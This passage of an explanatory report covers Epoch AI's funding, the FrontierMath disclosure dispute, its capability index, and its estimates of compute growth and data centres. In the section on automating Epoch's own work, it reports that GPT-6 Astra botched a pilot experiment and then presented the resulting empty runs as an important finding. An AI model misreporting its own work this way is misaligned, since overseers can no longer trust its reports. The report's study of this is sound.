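# Epoch AI's forecasts of AI capabilities, computing power and economic growth, late 2025 to 2026

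## What is Epoch AI, and what kinds of forecast does it make?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that gathers data on artificial intelligence and uses it to describe, and sometimes forecast, how the technology develops. Its researchers estimate how much computing power goes into AI models, test how capable the models are, and study how they may affect the economy. Governments, investors, AI companies and other forecasters use its figures.

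According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the group began in 2021 as volunteers who recorded details of hundreds of machine learning models. The success of a 2022 paper on the growth of computing power in AI led them to found an organisation to continue the work. It operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established body that lends a project its legal status, until it became an independent charity with its own board in early 2025. Co-founder Jaime Sevilla is chief executive, according to his staff profile, Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*. He sits on the board with María de la Lama, who heads operations, and with Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, two researchers who have published their own AI forecasts. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) listed 21 full-time staff, $5 million spent and $10.3 million raised.

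In October 2025 Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability fitted to AI models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The paper behind the index followed by December. On 8 January 2026 Epoch opened a database of AI chip sales, and in February it published reports on robots and on benchmarks of economically useful work. In early autumn it published estimates of how fast the price of AI is falling and how many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) the world's chips could run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the ECI (4 November), a new way to compare chips (9 November) and a trial of six models on Epoch's own office work (17 November). The newest item, dated 3 December, is a survey in which US adults could barely tell recent AI-generated images from real ones.

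### Who pays

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from grants and donations, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is by far the largest donor it lists. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $47.8 million since June 2022. Nearly half of that is a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's work. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its AI governance grants, told Epoch that its reports often supply numbers for the funder's own analysis of when advanced AI will arrive.

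Epoch also sells services, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the hedge fund Bridgewater, the EU AI Office and the British government. It does not lobby or recommend policies, and it says that when choosing partners it looks for full editorial independence over anything publishable. It also holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that these would pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch therefore has a financial stake in the growth of the industry it forecasts, but it discloses this, so readers can allow for it.

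Two ties to AI companies deserve more attention. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, and two of the paper's five authors work there. Epoch now uses the method to rank Google's models against those of its competitors. The results show no obvious bias towards Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 led the paper's own ranking, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record. The code is public, so anyone who distrusts the choice of benchmarks can change it and refit the scale, which takes seconds to compute.

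Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI did more damage. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In Epoch's tests, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2%. OpenAI then unveiled its o3 model with a score a little above 25%. The public learned only that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, Fortune (2025) reported. A contractor complained online that contributing mathematicians had not been told, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

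Epoch AI published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Besiroglu had described that set as unseen by OpenAI, but under the terms OpenAI would receive the 50 questions without the answers. Epoch was still finalising the set that January, after OpenAI had announced the o3 score. The contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it publicly, but Epoch conceded that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying.

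Sevilla later acknowledged in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and name their funders on release. OpenAI has remained a customer. It commissioned a harder tier of 50 problems, 20 of them in a private holdout, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data. It seems reasonable to trust an OpenAI model's FrontierMath score less than another company's unless the score comes from the holdout. FrontierMath is also one of dozens of benchmarks used in the ECI, so it should affect a widely tested model's ECI score only slightly.

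### Benchmarks and computing power

A benchmark is useful for comparing models only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 is far more capable. Similarly, two strong models would both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, even if one were better than the other. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum. This tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which is too soon for any single benchmark to show a long trend. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale to get around this problem.

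The basic unit of computing power is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Inference is running the trained model, which happens every time someone asks it a question or gives it a job. A company needs chips for training, inference and experiments. Epoch concluded from press reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

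Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. A chip that does arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The world total passed 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The figure is an estimate from financial reports and analysts' numbers, because exact sales are often secret. H100e doesn't account for a chip's memory or how quickly chips exchange data, which also affect inference, so two collections of chips with equal H100e can differ in how much AI work they get through. The Inference Performance Index, a chip comparison that Epoch introduced in November 2026, is an attempt to correct for that.

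### From yearly growth to doubling time

Epoch states some growth rates as a multiple per year and others as a doubling time, and newspapers quote whichever sounds better. The conversion is short. Suppose a quantity multiplies by g every year. After t years it has multiplied by g to the power t. It has doubled when that power equals 2, and taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / ln g years. In months:

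doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Training compute for frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, has grown 5× a year since 2020. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 5 is 1.609, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which works out at 9 months. Both rates stood in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* on 5 November 2026. Put as doubling times they look fairly close, but over three years the first multiplies a quantity by 125 and the second by about 16. (They also measure different things: the first concerns the training of individual models, the second all the chips that the industry buys.)

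The formula is useful for checking published claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Ho and colleagues converted their capability scale into time horizons and got growth of about 7.6× a year, which implies doubling every 4.1 months. Their footnote gives roughly 4 months, but their main text gives around 5, and people are more likely to quote the main text.

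The ECI itself has no fixed doubling time, because it rises by a number of points each year rather than by a percentage. Epoch also chose the zero of the scale for convenience, so a "doubled" ECI score would mean nothing.

### Trends, conditional results and opinions

People cite "Epoch's forecast" for statements that have quite different standing.

Some of Epoch's forecasts extend measured trends into the future. Epoch reports that frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, which is a claim about the past, and adds that such trends appear set to continue through 2030, which is a forecast. Ho and colleagues did the same for capabilities. They found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their paper's scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend for three years, to October 2028, gave a gain of 1.65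 units. They call this extrapolation naive because it takes no account of what drives the trend.

The interval covers error in measuring the slope, but not the chance that the slope changes. For example, quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023, but in *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report slower growth since then. Extending the 2023 rate for two years gives 36-fold growth, compared with about sixfold at the later rate.

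Other statements are conditional, describing what would follow if certain assumptions held. The main example is GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), Epoch's simulation of investment, automation and growth. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI warns that the outputs are not its own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. It adds that some odd results may come from the software failing to find the right solution, and advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists. Such warnings tend to be left out when the results are repeated. Epoch's impact report describes GATE as illustrating how AI "could" bring explosive growth, meaning growth of world output above 30% a year, and only the word "could" marks the claim as conditional.

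A simpler calculation shows how much the conditions can matter. The Epoch researcher Jason Li estimated how many AI agents could run at once on the chips shipped through 2027. According to a summary by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the same chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents if the agents are frontier models, or almost 2 billion if they are cheap ones. Neither figure is a forecast of how many agents there will be, since that depends on whether anyone has work for them, which Li leaves open.

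The remaining statements are the judgements of one to three researchers. They usually appear in Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which carries a notice that posts give their authors' views and not necessarily those of Epoch as a whole. Readers can easily forget this when the author is Sevilla, who runs Epoch. He has written for the newsletter, and in September 2025 he and his colleague Yafah Edelman forecast AI progress to 2040 on Epoch's podcast. Staff opinions also differ a good deal. For example, one co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while Besiroglu, who had coordinated the GATE project, left with three other employees to found Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work.

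Where Epoch AI publishes a piece is only a rough guide to the kinds of statement it contains. A May 2026 newsletter post on whether computing power would run short is partly measurement, because it relies on estimates of global inference capacity, while formal reports also contain guesses. It is safer to check whether each sentence describes data, follows from stated assumptions, or gives someone's opinion.

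### How the pieces connect

Epoch's projects range from satellite images of building sites to mathematics problems, and the loop at the centre of GATE connects them. Investment buys chips, and Epoch tracks both through company accounts and sales estimates. The chips train and run models, whose capabilities Epoch tracks with benchmarks and the ECI. More capable models automate tasks that people do now. There is less evidence for this step, and in the November 2026 trial on Epoch's own work, none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Automation then raises output, which pays for more investment. AI companies' revenue partly measures this last step, but Epoch relies on the simulation for the economy as a whole.

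## How does Epoch measure AI capabilities, and is progress speeding up?

The ECI borrows its core from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score, between 0 and 1, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. More capable models should score higher, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150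 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength well but saturates quickly, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range of capabilities.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

The formula also works backwards, from a score to a capability:

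capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and model C scored 50% on X and 20% on Y. C's capability then equals X's difficulty and is 13.9 points below Y's, so Y is 13.9 points harder than X. Model A took only X and scored 80%, so its capability is 13.9 points above X's difficulty. Model B took only Y and scored 50%, so its capability equals Y's difficulty, which is also 13.9 points above X's. A and B are therefore equally capable, although they took different tests and scored 80% and 50%.

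Real scores are noisy and the slopes aren't known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They dropped models with three or fewer scores, then used least squares, in which a program searched for the values that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The program didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

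The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI defines those two models' scores as 130 and 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best estimate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change, which are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Each run generates thousands of complete sets of plausible capabilities, so one can count how often model A beats model B across them. The published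 score is now the average of a model's range, with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. Epoch also made the entry rule stricter. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

The new method cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes a perfect score to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. This is probably because the replacement score changes the capability implied by the formula. With ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty but 99% implies only 22, and we can't determine from a perfect score which is closer to the model's actual capability.

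### Evidence of a speed-up

Epoch has published several estimates of how much faster frontier AI capabilities are now improving, and they differ somewhat. The later estimates involve reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024.

| Source | What it compares | Slower rate (ECI points a year) | Faster rate (ECI points a year) | Ratio |
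|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Record-setting models before and after April 2024 | 8 (0.352 units) | 16 (0.689 units) | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | The same, with newer data | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Record-setting non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |

The first two estimates put all record-setting models in one series and date the change in its slope. The November figures come from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which overlap in time because non-reasoning models kept improving until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the data Epoch AI published with this comparison, the non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, so it leaves out the earlier rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, a jump of about 4 points over the best non-reasoning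 model of that month. Two lines can show such a jump as a gap between them, but a single bent line can only show it as faster growth. That may also be why the bend falls in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out.

A line that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead tested how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to early data only, checked its predictions against later AI models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by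 their average error over the following six months.

On the ECI, time horizons and maths, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test did not establish a growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a similar problem with time horizons, where four curves fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. It seems safe to say that progress on these measures sped up in 2024, but it is much less clear whether it is still speeding up.

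WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. One explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Another is that its data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect. If the first explanation is right, the speed-up covers fewer kinds of work than the headline result suggests. The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and maths, where models are easy to train because a computer can check their answers and reward correct ones. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to grade.

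Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect the next acceleration early. In artificial data where progress suddenly doubled in speed, it detected the change within two to three months when noise was moderate. But in artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. The real 2024 speed-up, at 1.95×, fell just short of their 2× threshold for an alarm. They recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence.

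### How much comes from better algorithms?

Models improve partly because companies spend more computing power on training them and partly because each FLOP achieves more. Ho and colleagues separated the two with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps when the training recipe stays the same, and b represents the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168 in the paper's units, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points.

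Using k, they subtracted the contribution of compute from each frontier model's capability and found that b had risen by 0.297 units a year. Gaining 0.297 units from compute alone would take exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. Equivalently, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1× a year (no progress in algorithms) to 50×. Small differences in k change it a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives an estimate of about 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives about 20×. A lower k means that compute helps less, so better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. Including the statistical error in the trend of b extends the range down to 1× for Llama 2 and up to 50× for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong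 reason to exclude it.

Training compute has grown about 5× a year, which adds 0.27 units a year at the average k. This is about half of the frontier's rise of 0.55 units a year, which suggests that compute and algorithms contributed about equally. The estimate is based on only twelve models, none of them a reasoning model, and assumes k is the same at every scale of compute. Some inventions might help large training runs more than small ones, but there was too little data to test this.

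### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues expected the frontier to gain 1.65 units in the three years to October 2028. That is about 39 ECI points, which would take it from GPT-5's 150 to around 189. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November 2026, so the frontier had gained 24 of the 39 points in the first 13 of the 36 months. If it continues at 14 points a year, it will reach 189 around the end of 2027.

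The forecast was low partly because it used the average slope over the whole period, including the slower years before April 2024. The faster slope since then would have added about 49 points over three years and predicted roughly 168 for November 2026, which is still 6 points too low. Claude Fable 5.2 also beat the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But a single record doesn't establish a new trend, and Epoch had changed its method only a week earlier. GPT-5 is still at 150 under the new method, but the change may have spread out the scores above that.

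The paper also converted its forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ECI allows only a rough check on this. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The paper's conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher, which is nearly five doublings and would put its horizon at about 84 hours, or two working weeks. Three more doublings would bring the horizon to 17 weeks at a score of 189, so the forecast fits this rule of thumb well.

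The 17-week figure fits the paper's formula less well. For the forecast score, which the paper rounds to 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 forty-hour weeks. Small differences in the assumed doubling rate compound over three years, so 17 weeks is only a rough guide, even if the capability forecast is accurate.

### Problems with a single number

A single capability score doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability. The other, which he called "Claudiness",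 is being good at coding but poor at vision and maths, as Claude models often are.

Epoch now publishes separate scores for some fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software engineering, so a programmer choosing by overall score would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

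Researchers outside Epoch have split the index into four skills and added human scores. The skills are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. By late summer 2026 the best models were ahead of every group of humans on scientific knowledge but still behind human experts on abstract puzzles. Four skills describe the models better than one, but the positions of both models and humans are less certain, because the data were too sparse to determine the four skills without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

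There is still a good case for the single number. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons for held-out models, it explained 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test.

The uncertainty intervals assume that a single scale is right, and they widen as models outgrow the available tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this widening with a simplified version of the index, in which a score of 50% on the hardest private FrontierMath problems implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% implies 176, give or take 4. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no intervals only because they define the scale.

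The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. It combined 41 of them in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, and Ho and colleagues think their own selection leaned towards maths and reasoning. The method treats each benchmark as one unit, so splitting one in two would double its influence without adding information. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

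### Benchmarks and real work

According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Anson Ho concluded in January 2026 that forecasters' predictions for 2025 had been mostly right about benchmarks, with mixed results on real-world impacts. We may therefore learn little from a correct forecast of the ECI about how much work AI will take over.

Epoch has tried to measure that more directly by giving AI tasks from Epoch's own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho describes spending 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks that people had done at Epoch, trying to get AI agents to complete them. The agents failed all three. In October 2026 Epoch published a larger trial with six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met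 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

AI may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria first. They were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at ones that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to know enough to catch such a mistake, and checking the work would use up some of the time saved.

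In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two models at the top of the ECI were among the six that fell short of the employee standard in November. The trial is small and covers only one research institute's work, so it can't show how AI would do in other offices. It is also biased towards tasks that AI fails at. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will always make its staff look hard to replace. The number of tasks removed would then be a better sign of progress than the average score.

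## How fast is computing power growing, and what could slow it?

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6× according to Epoch AI. Training costs have grown by only 3.5× a year, and cheaper computing roughly accounts for the difference. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 49% covers only the years since 2023 and performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending.

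Companies disclose little about their training runs, so outsiders have to work out the compute from other facts. If they know a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, they can multiply the two, since training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). If they know the hardware instead, they can use

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved

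An H100 chip can do 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. A hundred thousand of them, running for 100 days at 30% of that speed, would do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch lists. When a company doesn't reveal such figures, researchers have to guess them from press reports, known data centers or similar models.

Such guesses matter most for recent models. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You concedes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so the 5× rate is more reliable for 2020 to 2024 than for 2026. As a rough check, OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, at the bottom of Epoch's range, though that total includes experiments and inference.

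### Chips sold and chips installed

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6× in 2023. Spending and prices again explain most of this growth. Capital spending by hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, has grown about 1.7× a year, and computing power per dollar has grown about 1.49× a year, which together give 2.5×. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Google's chips showed no lull, as their supplier, Broadcom, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters to the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

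The installed stock of computing power is the accumulated total of past sales. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, or doubled every seven months. That rate includes the surge of 2023 and can't last if sales grow at only 2.5× a year. Josh You estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. If sales grow 2.5× a year, 2026 will add 33 million and the stock will grow 2.7×. Its growth will then slow to 2.6× in 2027 and keep approaching 2.5× after that.

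Not all sold chips are running. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Running every chip sold by then at full power would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), close to the peak demand of New York State. To get this figure, Epoch AI added up the chips' maximum rated power and multiplied by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Actual use is lower because the chips rarely all run at full power at the same time.

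### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch keeps a database of AI data centers to track where the chips went, which sales figures don't show. On 3 December 2026, the database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that warehouses lack.

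Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how the estimate works. Seven cooling towers stand beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the number and size of the fans, a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives a capacity of 210.5 MW (megawatts). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, so the model did very well here. Epoch then applies two formulas:

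IT power = total cooling capacity / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the capacity for computing equipment alone. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, and Epoch assumes it is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

Epoch AI then estimates how many chips the power can support. In its *Google Omaha*, each building has 79 MW of IT power. The first opened in April 2024 and is assumed to hold TPU v5e chips, an older Google design rated at 225 watts. Servers and other IT equipment raise the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74, so 79 MW supports about 202,000 chips. Each has 0.2 times the computing power of an H100, for a total of 40,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The second building has 48,000 H100e, and the third, which opened around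 June 2026, has 111,000. A fifth, expected in 2028, would have about 400,000. Newer chips would thus raise computing power per building tenfold in about four years with no increase in IT power, and an error in the assumed chip type can affect the estimate more than an error in the power.

Omaha also shows that estimating power from fans alone can be misleading. Cooling capacity of 210.5 MW should imply at least 175 MW of IT power, more than twice what Epoch credits to a building there. Spare cooling towers might explain the difference. Epoch believes that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building. Standard Amazon buildings have no visible fans, so Epoch has to rely on permits and company statements for them.

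Epoch AI's estimates sometimes get the chip type wrong too. According to its *AI data centers updates*, the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November 2026, while the site's estimated power fell by only 1%. Opening dates are often guesses. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is missing.

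### Did five sites reach a gigawatt on time?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that five sites would likely each pass 1 GW of facility power, enough for about a million US homes, between January and July 2026. None did so in its forecast month, judging by Epoch's later estimates.

| Site | Forecast month (2026) | IT power that month | When it passed 1 GW of facility power |
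|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January | 626 MW | March, at about 1.1 GW |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February | 239 MW | June, at about 1.3 GW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March (borderline) | 321 MW | Never: finished at about 0.8 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 368 MW | Not by 30 November, at about 0.8 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | 412 MW | November, at about 1.2 GW |

Two sites passed the mark within the forecast window, and a third passed it later in the year. The facility figures for the first four sites use Epoch's default ratios, but the two that fell short would still do so at the higher ratio of 1.4. Abilene's figure uses Epoch's estimate of 147 MW per building, and its date is the least certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings open on 1 November, based on their progress compared with an earlier building's. Oracle,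 which owns the chips, has given no date.

The sites fell short for different reasons. At New Carlisle, Indiana, five buildings still had unfinished generators in February, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch's *Colossus 2* describes a build in stages, in which a second large group of chips started up only in April and a third by mid-June. At Fayetteville, Georgia, the size was wrong, and Epoch's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 636 MW of IT power for the completed site. Epoch's *Meta Prometheus* describes tents that looked complete in August but still had to be connected to on-site gas plants. Epoch had also counted six buildings there by mistake, as it acknowledged in its *Changelog*, and had thought more of Abilene was running until Oracle posted in April that only 200 MW was.

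Another forecast from the same announcement was more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, at 1.4 million H100e. Around the start of December, Epoch ranked it first, with 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power. Epoch had listed the site at 1.1 million H100e only days earlier, so part of the increase may come from a revised estimate.

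New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in March 2026, and by October it had passed 1 GW on IT power alone. Epoch was therefore out of date when it described the largest AI data centers as "approaching a gigawatt" on its dashboard of 5 November.

Epoch now estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. New Carlisle took 25 months from the first land clearing, and Abilene took 29. Colossus 2 took under 16 months, helped by an existing building, though xAI had projected 12. A developer who wants a new gigawatt site in 2029 would normally have to start by 2027, so Epoch can use construction already under way to anticipate the next two or three years.

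Even so, Epoch AI's projections for a site can change. The November dashboard projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. *Meta Hyperion*, revised on 27 November, projects 2.8 million by the end of 2028 and 5.2 million by the end of 2029. Three of the site's buildings were complete in September 2026, but Epoch doesn't expect them to start operating until the gas plants next to the site do.

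### How long a training run can last

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs. Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI thinks this will soon stop paying off. A company with a fixed release date can start early with today's chips and algorithms, or wait and train for less time with better ones. Suppose improvements multiply the value of a day's training by G each year. A run of d years starts with tools that are d years old at the deadline, so the work it gets done is proportional to

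d × G^(−d)

The best length for a training run, in years, is d = 1 / ln G, where G is the combined yearly improvement in algorithms and hardware. Epoch assumed that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, so G is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, at one site or several. Runs may also stop getting longer sooner than Epoch calculated. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and hardware improves at the newer figure of 1.49×, the best length for a run is only 5.5 months. But the estimate for algorithms is very uncertain,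 so 5.5 months is a rough figure.

### Power and money

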